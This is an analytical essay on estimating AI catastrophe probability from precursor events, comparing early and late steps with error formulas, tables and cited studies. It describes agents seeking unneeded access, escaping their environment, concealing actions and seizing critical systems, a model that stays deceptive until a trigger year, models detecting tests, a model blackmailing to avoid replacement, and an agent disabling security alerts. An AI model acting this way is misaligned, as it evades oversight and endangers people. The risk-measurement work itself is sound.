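# Early or late warning events: precision and validity in estimating the probability of AI catastrophe

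## What are early-step and late-step precursors, and why choose between them?

An AI catastrophe is harm caused by an artificial intelligence (AI) system on such a scale that even one occurrence would be too many. Developers, governments and safety researchers want to know how probable one is. Analysts estimate the probability of most harms by dividing the number of cases by the number of occasions when the harm could have occurred, but they can't do this for a harm that has never happened. They can instead count *precursors*, which are observable events that lie on a path to a catastrophe but are not catastrophes themselves. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by acting on a computer) may look for a password that its task does not require, or delete the log of its own activity, long before anyone comes to harm.

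An *early step* is a precursor that comes many steps before the harm, and a *late step* is one that comes just before it. Early steps happen often enough for researchers to estimate their frequency well, but much more must go wrong before the harm occurs, and nobody has measured how often that happens. Late steps leave little to guess about what follows, but they are so rare that researchers may never observe one. Anyone estimating the probability of the harm therefore has to choose which kind of step to count.

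Safety engineers faced this choice well before AI researchers did. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), which drew on aviation, nuclear power, chemicals and health care, lists abundance as one of the main attractions of studying precursors, because more data can reduce uncertainty about how likely an accident is. It also warns that an organisation may miss dangerous events nobody anticipated if staff report only severe ones, but that false alarms may overwhelm the people who read the reports if staff report everything.

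### A harm that leaves no record

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, by the Alignment Research Center, states the problem for AI. The Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety, defines catastrophic behaviour as behaviour that must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life on Earth meets this definition, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian does not, although that outcome is also bad.

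The Center's worked case is a powerful engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action. Suppose a second program, a catastrophe detector, can tell whether a suggested action would lead to large-scale harm. The goal is to estimate the probability that the detector fires on the assistant's suggestion for a project description drawn at random from a specified distribution. The obvious method is to run the assistant on many such descriptions and count the alarms, but if the probability is very low, even billions of samples may contain no catastrophic case. A red team, a group that tries to provoke failures, may also find nothing, and any failure it does find shows that the failure is possible but not how often it happens.

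An event with probability *p* occurs on average once in 1/*p* runs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that when the probability is well below 1/*n*, the average over *n* samples is almost always zero, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Yet over ten billion uses, a system with the higher probability of failure would be expected to fail once, while a system with the lower one would almost certainly never fail.

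Such small probabilities matter because AI systems run so often. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that with more than a billion people running agents, a one-in-a-billion failure could still happen many times. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about behaviour that developers never saw before release.

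OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a practical limit on counting. The researchers take recent conversations with an older model, delete its last reply, have the new model write a replacement, and count the bad replacements. According to OpenAI, this method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, even though the company has access to its own traffic and the project analysed roughly 1.3 million conversations.

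The Alignment Research Center proposes calculating the probability from the model's internal structure instead. If a catastrophe required 20 features of the network to be active at once, and each was active 1 time in 100, the product of those probabilities would be 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to estimate by sampling. The Center's later post *Competing with sampling* describes a smaller case with three independent conditions, each true one time in a million. Estimating them separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas waiting for all three to occur together would take about 10¹⁸. Calculating the probability from the model's structure would be better than counting precursors if it worked on real systems, but it does not yet. The results in the Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* cover only untrained networks with random weights, and the Center describes extending them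 to trained networks as much harder.

We can also estimate a tiny probability by multiplying the moderate probabilities of several events that an outside observer can record, without seeing inside the network.

### The chain and its arithmetic

Take an agent that does office work on a company's computers. One path to catastrophe has five steps:

1. The agent looks for access that its task does not need.
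2. It obtains that access.
3. It acts outside the environment in which it has permission to work.
4. It conceals what it has done.
5. It gains control of a critical system, such as part of a power grid.

After the fifth step, either the catastrophe happens or, more often, something stops it. A *session* is one unit of observed activity, here the agent's attempt at a single task. The steps are nested, so every session that reaches step 3 has also passed through steps 1 and 2.

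The *reach rate* of a step in the chain is the share of all sessions that get at least that far. A *link* is the probability that a session reaches the next step, given that it has reached the current one. The *continuation probability* from a step is the probability that a session ends in catastrophe, given that it has reached that step, and it equals the product of the remaining links.

The numbers in the following table are invented, chosen only because they are easy to multiply.

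| Step | Reach rate | Next link | Continuation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Looks for unneeded access | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 2. Obtains it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3. Acts outside its environment | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 4. Conceals this | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5. Controls a critical system | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

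In every row, the reach rate times the continuation probability comes to 1 in 100 million. This is no accident of the numbers. Write *p* for the probability that a session ends in catastrophe, *r*ₖ for the reach rate of step *k*, and *c*ₖ for the continuation probability from that step. Then, for every step *k*,

*p* = *r*ₖ × *c*ₖ

If every catastrophe passes through step *k*, then the sessions that end in catastrophe are a fraction *c*ₖ of the sessions that reach step *k*. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity, written out link by link, to estimate how often a chatbot produces extremely long or repetitive replies. Its steps are rising thresholds on a single score, so any reply above a high threshold is also above the lower ones. The steps in the agent example are different kinds of event, so using the identity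 there requires an argument that each step is necessary for catastrophe.

The identity requires only that each step be necessary for the catastrophe. The links need not be independent, because each already takes the earlier steps as given. The Center's product of 20 features does need independence, or something close to it. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding Accident Precursors* defines a precursor as something without which the accident could not come about "in a given scenario". Because necessity holds only within a given scenario, the product omits any catastrophe that skips the step or comes by another path. The Academy's main report used a much looser definition, under which a precursor is any condition, event or sequence that precedes and leads up to an accident. That definition suits a reporting system meant for learning about surprises, but it does not justify the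 multiplication.

The identity therefore gives no reason to prefer one step over another. An analyst who counts at step 1 measures a factor of 1 in 100 and has to judge a factor of 1 in a million. An analyst who counts at step 5 has to measure something that happens once in a million sessions, but only has to judge whether control of a critical system leads to disaster 1 time in 100 or, say, 1 time in 10. The choice of step determines which part of the answer comes from data and which part still has to come from a model, an analogy or expert opinion.

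A continuation probability can sometimes be calculated instead of guessed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official version is the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that a reactor core is damaged given that a particular triggering event, such as a loss of outside power, has occurred. Analysts calculate it from a risk model of the plant. Under the Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), such an event generally counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. By these thresholds, step 1 of the invented chain would only just qualify as a precursor, and step 4 would be significant.

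For an AI agent the calculation is harder. Yang and colleagues define the chance that a bad event will eventually occur given everything the model has written so far, which is closely related to the continuation probability. They observe that it would be the ideal guide for finding rare failures, but that computing it exactly means adding up all possible continuations. GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model by present standards, has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of only ten tokens (the word fragments in which such models write). Before the model has written anything, this chance is the same probability the analyst originally wanted to estimate. Similarly, the earlier a step comes in a chain, the more of the original problem remains in the factor the analyst has to judge.

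### Precision, power, validity and log error

*Precision* is how little an estimate would vary if someone repeated the same observation. In 100,000 sessions of the invented agent, about 1,000 would reach step 1. Another 100,000 sessions might give 970 or 1,030, which hardly changes the estimate. Only about one of the original 100,000 sessions would reach step 4, and another 100,000 could easily give none or three.

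*Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects a difference that really exists. Suppose a new version of the agent reaches every step half as often. The count at step 1 falls from about 1,000 to about 500, which is easy to detect. At step 4, the expected count falls from one to one half, which is too small a change to distinguish the two versions from the record.

*Validity* is how well the rate of a precursor reflects the probability of the catastrophe itself, and running more sessions does not improve it. If the new version looks for unneeded access half as often but is twice as likely to carry on to the end once it finds it, the count at step 1 shows a clear and very precise improvement even though the probability of catastrophe has not changed.

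Because the probabilities are so small, it makes little sense to state errors as differences. An error of 1 in 100,000 is negligible for step 1 but makes an estimate for step 5 meaningless. Analysts therefore state errors as factors. For example, OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5 for its forecasts. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.67 in 100,000. *Log error* is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of an estimate. A log error of 0.7 means uncertainty by about a factor of two either way, 2.3 means a factor of ten, and 4.6 means a factor of a hundred. Taking logarithms turns the factors multiplied along the chain into terms that add, so an analyst can express the errors in the measured factor and the judged factor on the same scale.

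Measured factors can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to small counts. The largest error in OpenAI's forecasts for its GPT-5.4 model concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a predicted rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 and an observed rate of 35.2, about 21 times as high. It attributes most of the gap to differences between the simulated and real settings. The behaviour was harmless and common enough to count, but the forecast could be checked only because the real rate became known after release, and nobody would want to obtain that check for a catastrophe.

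### What a system can do and what it tends to do

The same list of steps can describe a chain about capability or a chain about propensity. In a capability chain, testers tell the agent to attempt the harmful task, usually in a simulated environment, and record how far it gets. The reach rate is the share of attempts that succeed up to a given step. In a propensity chain, the agent does ordinary work without being asked for anything harmful, and the reach rate is the share of sessions in which it takes the step anyway.

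The five-step example is a chain about propensity, but some of its links also depend on ability. Propensity determines whether the agent looks for access it does not need, but whether it gets that access depends on its skill and on how well the company protects its passwords. A capability test can therefore help estimate some of the links. If an agent instructed to break out of its environment succeeds in 3 attempts out of 10, that is evidence about how often an attempt succeeds. It is not evidence that the agent would break out in 3 of 10 ordinary sessions, and using the figure as a reach rate in the chain would greatly inflate the estimate.

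Mistakes of this kind are easy to make because most published test results do not come from ordinary sessions. Williams and colleagues note that developers usually pick evaluation prompts for being difficult, severe or adversarial. Such prompts are sensible for finding weaknesses but of little use for estimating how often those weaknesses appear. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, they add. Eshra and colleagues' probabilities apply to prompts generated artificially as a common standard for comparing models, and they warn against reading these probabilities as rates in real use.

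A reach rate is always specific to a population of sessions, and that population can change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the extreme case of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If we used sessions from any earlier year, we would get a very precise estimate of zero for its reach rate at every step of the chain.

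## Which step gives the smallest total error?

Counting events at a later step makes the measured rate of reaching that step less certain, but leaves fewer links between that step and catastrophe to estimate by judgment. An analyst who can roughly estimate both errors can work out which step gives the smallest total.

### The error formula

Suppose an analyst has records of *N* sessions, of which *n* reached step *k*. The estimate of the probability of catastrophe is

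*p* ≈ (*n* / *N*) × (the product of the remaining links, as judged)

If the errors in these factors are independent, the variances of their logarithms add. Each variance is the square of a log error, so

(total log error)² ≈ 1/*n* + (the sum of the squared log errors of the remaining links)

The term 1/*n* is the sampling variance. Counts of rare events roughly follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The U.S. Department of Transportation uses this approximation for yearly crash counts, and notes that it may take years of data to narrow down the underlying crash rate at a single location. If we expect *n* events, the count typically varies by √*n*, or 1/√*n* as a fraction of the count. A small fractional error is nearly equal to the error in the logarithm, and squaring it gives 1/*n*. *A self-similarity principle for the computation of rare event probability* (2019)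 gives the same scaling for simulated rare events. With 100 events, we can estimate a rate to within about 10%, and with 10,000 events, to within about 1%. The number of sessions affects precision only by changing the count, so ten events in a thousand sessions and ten in a million give equally precise estimates of their respective rates.

The approximation is unreliable when the count is very small. If the expected count is one, there is a 37% chance of recording no events, and the formula can't be used then because zero has no logarithm. That chance falls to less than 1 in 20,000 when the expected count is ten. The error also becomes lopsided. For a single observed event, the formula gives a 95% range of 0.14 to 7.1 for the expected count, while the exact Poisson range is 0.025 to 5.6, so the formula's lower limit is more than five times too high. For ten observed events, the two ranges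 nearly agree (5.4 to 18.6 against 4.8 to 18.4).

*Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) examines the more general question of whether a simple proportion can give meaningful guarantees when nobody knows how small the true probability is. *Safe Start* (2026) uses Chebyshev's inequality, a cruder bound that holds for any count. Under that bound, an estimate needs about 80 expected events to be within 50% of the truth with 95% confidence, compared with only about 15 under the Poisson approximation.

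The second term is the link variance, which quantifies the problem of validity. A link with a log error of 0.8 is uncertain by a factor of about 2.2 either way. Five such links remain after step 1, including the one from control of a critical system to the catastrophe, and only one remains after step 5. Running more sessions does not reduce this term. In *Research into the Validity of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*, Hauer and Garder (1986) worked out how to measure the validity of near-misses on roads from empirical evidence, but they had data on actual crashes.

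AI researchers usually have to estimate the links themselves. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes turning a benchmark result into a deployment risk by multiplying it by other factors. Current benchmarks don't report those factors, so researchers have to estimate them from deployment data and domain knowledge. The paper's own calculation is only an illustration.

A log error of 0.8 per link is probably optimistic. The median error of 1.5 in OpenAI's forecasts corresponds to a log error of about 0.6 if the errors follow a bell curve, and those forecasts drew on real conversations. A link that nobody has observed should be harder to get right. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated probabilities from experts as one obstacle to networks of conditional probabilities. In some cases,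 forecasters may have nothing to calibrate on. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common inputs can predict the rare scores.

### The five steps with a million sessions

The table below applies the formula to the invented chain, with one million sessions and a log error of 0.8 for each link. The last two columns express the total log error as factors. The estimate should be within the first factor of the truth about two-thirds of the time, and within the second about 95% of the time.

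| Step counted | Expected events | Sampling variance | Link variance | Total log error | Factor (two in three) | Factor (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 3.20 | 1.79 | 6.0 | 33 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 2.56 | 1.60 | 5.0 | 23 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.01 | 1.92 | 1.39 | 4.0 | 15 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 3.6 | 12 |

Step 4 gives the smallest error, although it has only ten events compared with 10,000 at step 1. The true probability in this example is 1 in 100 million, and an analyst counting at step 4 would have a 95% range from about 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 million, which is still very wide. At step 1 the range is a factor of 33 either way. Almost none of that uncertainty comes from the counting, so multiplying the number of sessions by a hundred would leave the step 1 error at 1.79.

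With only 10,000 sessions, the expected counts at the first three steps fall to 100, 10 and 1, and the total log errors become 1.79, 1.63 and 1.71. Steps 4 and 5 would most likely record no events. Step 2 now gives the smallest error, again with ten expected events. Going from 10,000 sessions to a million therefore reduces the error of the best estimate from a factor of about 5 to about 3, entirely because events can be counted two steps later.

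These figures rest on the assumption that the errors in the judged links are independent, although the steps themselves need not be. An expert who overrates the security of one barrier will probably overrate the next one too, and then the errors add up instead of partly cancelling. Jackson and colleagues make a related criticism of simpler risk models, which treat variables as independent or only weakly correlated even when the later stages of an attack depend on the earlier ones.

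In the extreme case, the analyst misjudges every link by the same factor in the same direction. The log errors then add, rather than their squares, so two links contribute a variance of (2 × 0.8)² = 2.56 instead of 1.28, and five contribute 16 instead of 3.2. The total errors for steps 1 to 5 become 4.00, 3.20, 2.40, 1.63 and 1.28, so step 5 now has the smallest. The 95% factor for step 1 rises from 33 to about 2,500.

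By the formula, a correlation of only about 0.2 between the errors in the last two links gives steps 4 and 5 the same total error. But the formula makes step 5 look better than it is, because an analyst who relies on that step has a 37% chance of having no event to count. On these numbers, we would still prefer step 4 when the correlation is weak, and would risk using step 5 only if we thought the experts shared a strong bias.

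### When to stop moving later

If *q* is the link from the present step to the next, moving one step later multiplies the expected count by *q*, so the sampling variance grows from 1/*n* to 1/(*nq*). The analyst no longer has to judge that link, so its squared log error drops out of the total. By the same formula, the move reduces the total error as long as it adds less sampling variance than the squared log error it removes.

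Moving from step 3 to step 4 raises the sampling variance by 0.09 and lowers the link variance by 0.64, so the analyst should move. Going on to step 5 would lower the link variance by another 0.64 but raise the sampling variance by 0.9, so the analyst should stop at step 4. With links of 1 in 10 and a log error of 0.8, moving to the next step reduces the total error only if that step has an expected count above about 1.4.

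How far to go depends on how well the links are known. If experiments had measured each link to within a log error of 0.3, a factor of about 1.35, moving to the next step would be worthwhile only if about ten events were expected there. If each link were uncertain by a factor of ten, 0.17 expected events would be enough under the formula, which is absurd because the analyst would most likely find none. In practice, the best single step is usually the latest one that still yields a handful of events, reasonably five to ten. With five expected events, the chance of recording none is below 1%.

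The rule is based only on the next link, which is safe when the links are about equally uncertain. If a well-measured link comes just before a very poorly known one, the first move may not seem worthwhile, even though the two moves together greatly reduce the total error. Calculating the total error for every step avoids this problem and takes very little work.

An analyst who chooses the latest step with any events after looking through the record will also tend to overestimate the rate at that step, because this method favors steps where events happened to occur. Suppose the expected count at a step is one. If the analyst uses the step only when it has at least one event, the average count will be 1.58, an overestimate of 58%. If the expected count is 0.1, the overestimate is more than tenfold. Traffic researchers have a similar problem when they decide which near-misses are severe enough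 to extrapolate from. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold* (2025) warns that an arbitrary threshold can bias the resulting crash estimates, and treats the threshold as another quantity to estimate.

The simplest protection is to choose the step from expected counts before seeing the main record, which requires a rough prior estimate of the reach rates. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) measure how often users of Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, see content that breaks its rules. To plan the measurement for a new rule, they take a provisional rate from a small pilot or from a neighbouring rule. An agent developer could likewise estimate the rates of the early steps from a pilot of a few thousand sessions, though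 the rates of the late steps would still be guesses.

### Comparing two versions

Sometimes the analyst does not need the probability itself and only wants to know whether a new version of the agent is safer than the old one. With *r* for the reach rate at the chosen step and *c* for the continuation probability, the quantity of interest is a ratio:

*p*(new) / *p*(old) = [*r*(new) / *r*(old)] × [*c*(new) / *c*(old)]

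If the two versions behave alike after the chosen step, the second ratio is one. The links then cancel out of the comparison, so errors in estimating them don't affect it. This removes the main objection to early steps, which still have the advantage of a large count.

Detecting a change takes far fewer sessions at an early step than at a late one. Tests are usually designed to have 80% power and a 5% chance of a false positive when the versions do not differ. By the standard formula for two proportions, the number of sessions such a test needs per version to detect a halving of a small reach rate is about 47 divided by the old rate. That is about 4,700 sessions per version at step 1, and the number grows tenfold with each step, to 4.7 million at step 4 and 47 million at step 5.

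So the million sessions that made step 4 the best choice for an estimate are too few to compare two versions at that step. The expected counts would be ten and five, and by the same approximation the chance of detecting the halving would be only about one in four. An estimate accurate to within a factor of three can't reveal a twofold change, though it can still be useful when the alternative is accurate only to within a factor of six.

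Published studies of agents are mostly far smaller than this. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tests whether computer-using agents disclose information where they should not. It reports that its main study, with 117 cases, could detect differences no smaller than 11.7 percentage points at 80% power. In the invented chain, 117 ordinary sessions would contain about one instance of step 1 and almost certainly none of any later step.

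Researchers get round this by testing on cases where bad behaviour is common. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Clinicians compared two models on difficult conversations about mental health, and found 39% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o in a sample of 677. Finding 677 relevant messages at random would have meant going through nearly 7 million. Like other tests on deliberately hard cases, the comparison is evidence of which model does better on those cases, but not of how often either fails in use.

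All of this depends on the continuation probabilities being similar. Suppose the rate at step 1 halves and the count is large enough to make sampling error negligible. To be 95% confident that the probability of catastrophe has also fallen, the analyst must know the ratio of the two continuation probabilities to within a log error of about 0.35, or a factor of 1.4. That precision may be realistic when the only change is, say, a filter that blocks some requests before the agent sees them. It is much harder to justify after new training. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* treats the distribution of a model's most extreme risk scores as a property that training can change, so two versions with different training may well differ in their continuation probabilities, which the early count doesn't measure.

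A better statistical test can't fix the comparison at a late step either. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies processes with many stages, such as semiconductor production and long chains of AI reasoning, in which an inspector sees only the final result and wants to learn about an early stage. It compares two hypotheses that differ at one stage and agree about every stage after it. At each later stage, at most a fraction *η* of the statistical difference between the hypotheses survives. After *d* stages, at most *η*ᵈ of it is left, and the number of observations needed to tell the hypotheses apart grows at least as fast as (1/*η*)ᵈ. The "critical horizon" is the number of stages beyond which a given number of observations can't distinguish the hypotheses.

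In the invented chain, a session that has reached one step goes on to the next with probability 1 in 10, and a session that has dropped out stays out. The two kinds of session therefore look the same at the next step nine times out of ten, so *η* is at most 0.1 by Emadi's bound for overlapping outcomes. A difference between two versions at step 1 loses at least nine-tenths of its strength at each further step, which agrees with the tenfold growth in sample size above. With a million sessions and a halving at step 1, the horizon lies between three and four links. Step 5 is four links away, so no method could reliably detect the halving from the count at step 5 alone.

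The theorem concerns what late results can reveal about early stages, while a risk analyst usually cares about the reverse. It also assumes that the future depends only on the present state. A real agent might violate this assumption, for instance if sessions with an unusually aggressive search at step 1 were also more likely to end in concealment.

An inspection gives information only about the stages before it, so a count at step 1 can't register changes in later steps. A count at step 4 responds to changes anywhere in the first four steps, though only faintly. Emadi shows that evenly spaced inspections protect best against the worst case when every stage loses signal at the same rate. When the rates differ, inspections should be closer together where the loss is fastest. This is a reason to record more than one step, even if the headline figure is based on just one.

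### False alarms and missed events

The calculations so far assume that somebody knows which sessions reached which step. Usually a detector, often another language model, reads the sessions and flags some of them. It makes two kinds of mistake. Its *recall* is the share of real events that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of other sessions that it flags wrongly. Dobi and colleagues write the measured rate as

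measured rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

When an event is rare, false alarms can far outnumber real events. If the true rate is one in a million sessions and the detector raises one false alarm per 10,000 sessions, a million sessions will contain about one real event and produce about 100 false alarms. The detector classifies about 99.99% of harmless sessions correctly, but the rate estimated from its alarms is about a hundred times too high. OpenAI makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

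An analyst who knows the false-alarm rate can subtract the expected number of false alarms. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, a standard correction, does essentially this. The corrected estimate is right on average, but it still varies because the number of false alarms differs from one record to the next. The table below repeats the million-session example for a detector with perfect recall and one false alarm per 10,000 sessions at every step. The final column assumes the analyst knows the false-alarm rate exactly.

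| Step counted | Real events | False alarms | Measured rate is too high by a factor of | Total log error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 1.01 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 1.1 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 10 | 100 | 11 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 1 | 100 | 101 | 10 |

The best step moves back from 4 to 3. At step 4 the ten real events are about the size of the chance variation in the 100 false ones, and at step 5 the single real event is lost altogether. (A log error of 10 has no sensible interpretation except that the count is useless.)

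The false-alarm rate is also an estimate. To measure a rate of one in 10,000 to within 20%, reviewers need to see about 25 false alarms, which means checking about 250,000 harmless sessions. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, which in this example would be from step 3 onwards.

When the flagged sessions are few enough to read, an easier remedy is to check each one by hand. The detector produces 101 alarms at step 5, and a reviewer who can recognise the real event could go through all of them in a few days. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) takes a related approach in a search of police crash reports for cases involving pregnancy, which occur in about one report in a thousand. It first narrows the reports to a flagged group in which the apparent rate is about a thousand times higher, then corrects for the classifier's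 errors only within that group. Applied to all the reports, the same correction would be meaningless unless the false-alarm rate were close to zero. Similarly, because a session can't reach step 5 without passing through step 3, looking for step 5 only in sessions that have demonstrably reached step 3 removes nearly all the opportunities for a false alarm.

Reading the flagged sessions doesn't recover the events that the detector missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) finds a recall of about 0.2 for a language model used to judge conversations with agents that carry out transactions. At step 4, a detector with that recall would catch only about two of the ten real events. The analyst could multiply by five to compensate if the recall were well estimated, but the sampling variance would still rise from 0.1 to 0.5. Such corrections divide by the recall minus the false-alarm rate, and *Bias and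 Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that when this difference is small, the corrected figure becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply. *Catching One in Five* concludes that when the detector flags nothing, its output can't bound the true rate without independent human checks.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how different in size the two kinds of error can be. It analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions, and it distinguished the potential for distortion from evidence that distortion had happened. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Evidence that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%), and evidence of distorted action in 0.018%. The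 last two rates imply about 720 and 270 conversations, so their sampling errors are only a few per cent.

The classification errors could easily be larger. A first screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations that showed at least moderate potential or certain aggravating factors, and a second model rated what remained. More than 95% of the second model's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's. But "moderate" and "severe" are only one level apart, so this agreement is weak evidence that 0.076% is the right figure for the severe cases. The later events may also be undercounted, because a user who acts on bad advice and regrets it may never come back to say so. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual distortion are probably lower bounds, and the narrow intervals around those figures do not account for the missing cases.

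## How can an early-step rate mislead about the final harm?

The error formula treats each judged link as uncertain but right on average. But some errors are biased in one direction, and neither a larger record nor more experts will average them out. These errors arise when an early step has more than one cause, when harm can happen without that step, when developers train against it, and when a model acts differently because it recognises a test.

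### Accidents and intentions in one count

Suppose sessions reach step 1 of the invented chain for two reasons. In 99.9% of them the agent looks for unneeded access by accident, perhaps because it misread its instructions, and these sessions pass each of the five later links with probability 0.1. In the other 0.1% the agent is deliberately working towards the harm, and these sessions pass each link with probability 0.9. (For simplicity, the last link is now the same as the others.)

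An analyst who measures the first link finds the average of the two groups, 0.999 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.1008. If the analyst assumes that the other four links are about the same, the continuation probability comes to 0.1008⁵, or about 1 in 96,000. But the true figure is the average of the two groups' own continuation probabilities:

0.999 × 0.1⁵ + 0.001 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.0006

The true probability of the final harm is about 1 in 1,670, some 58 times higher than the estimate from step 1. With a log error of 0.8 per link, the 95% range for that estimate was a factor of 33 either way, so the true probability lies outside the range even though the count at step 1 is accurate.

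The links change along the chain because accidental sessions drop out much faster than deliberate ones:

| Step reached | Deliberate share of sessions | Next link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.9% | 0.107 |
| 3 | 7.5% | 0.16 |
| 4 | 42% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 87% | 0.79 |

Multiplying the five link rates in the last column gives the right answer, but using the first link's rate for all five can give the wrong one. If a session's chance of passing is the same at every link, this mistake can make the estimate too low but never too high, because the average of the fifth powers of these chances is never smaller than the fifth power of their average. The estimate could be too high if passing one link made the next harder, for instance because the agent had used up its time.

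The first link gives almost no warning. Even if the analyst knew that accidents pass it exactly 10% of the time, distinguishing 0.1008 from 0.1 with the usual 80% power would take about 1.1 million sessions that had already reached step 1. Counting at a later step helps more, but if the analyst applied 0.1008 to the remaining links, the estimated rate of the final harm would still be too low by a factor of 34 when counting at step 4 and by a factor of 8 when counting at step 5.

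The Alignment Research Center gives a reason to expect such mixtures. It argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for an AI system to take by chance, so systems that sometimes decide to cause harm will do so at much higher rates than benign systems that only make mistakes. The same reasoning applies to two kinds of session within one system.

The hidden difference can also lie in the situation. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct goals that it could protect only by doing something harmful. They combined 14 goals, such as avoiding replacement by a newer model, with 18 harms, such as blackmail, to make 252 conflicts. The model almost never acted harmfully in 62 of them and almost always did in 135. Five responses to the same conflict would therefore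 all be harmful in about half of the conflicts, but raising the average rate to the fifth power would give an estimate of at most about a quarter.

The size of this error depends on how likely the small group is to pass each link. If the deliberate sessions in the example passed each link with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 4. With probability 0.3, it would be about 20% too low. The 58-fold error requires a group of sessions that is both rare and very likely to pass each link, and nobody has shown that current models produce such a group.

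An analyst who suspects such a group can make separate estimates for the two kinds of session. A million sessions would contain about 10,000 at step 1, of which ten would be deliberate. Reviewers could read all 10,000 and pick out the deliberate ones if the difference were visible in the record. The Center notes that an analyst can tell deceptive systems from benign ones by noticing conditions under which a system might cause catastrophe on purpose, without knowing how often a benign system does so by accident.

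### Harm that skips the early step

If a catastrophe can happen without the chosen step, the product of reach rate and continuation probability needs a second term. With *b* for the probability of catastrophe in a session that never reaches step *k*,

*p* = *r*ₖ × *c*ₖ + (1 − *r*ₖ) × *b*

The count at step *k* contains no information about *b*. This matters most when the reach rate is low, which is also when the early count looks most reassuring.

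Jaipersaud and Creager measured both terms in a small setting. They first had the model choose between the harmful option and refusal with a single letter, then told it to call one of two tools, one that carried out the harm and one that declined. To learn what follows a choice the model rarely makes, they also wrote the letter into the transcript themselves. The model took the harmful action in 2,483 of 2,520 responses (98.5%) after an inserted harmful choice and in 71 of 2,520 (2.8%) after an inserted refusal.

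In this example, the early step is the harmful choice. If the model chose harm half the time, the route through refusal would account for only about 3% of harmful actions, and an analyst could ignore it. If the model chose harm 1 time in 1,000, multiplying the rates along the main route would predict a harmful action in about 1 response in 1,000. Including the route through refusal raises the estimate to about 1 in 34, and nearly all of those actions would follow a refusal. Even if the model never chose harm, 2.8% of responses would still include a harmful action.

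That extrapolation assumes that the 2.8% applies equally to conflicts in which the model would have refused anyway. Jaipersaud and Creager found that using the same two constants for every conflict predicted actions almost as well as using values that varied by conflict. But the constants would predict nearly as well even if harmful actions after refusal were absent from half the conflicts and twice as common in the rest. In some of the 71 responses, the model may have reverted to what it would have chosen without the inserted refusal. The size of the floor is also specific to this setup, because an agent that must call one of two tools has fewer ways to do nothing than a real agent.

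In at least one real case, an AI agent took a harmful step without the expected steps before it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and turned off security alerts. An analyst counting searches for unneeded access would have had no reason to flag that session.

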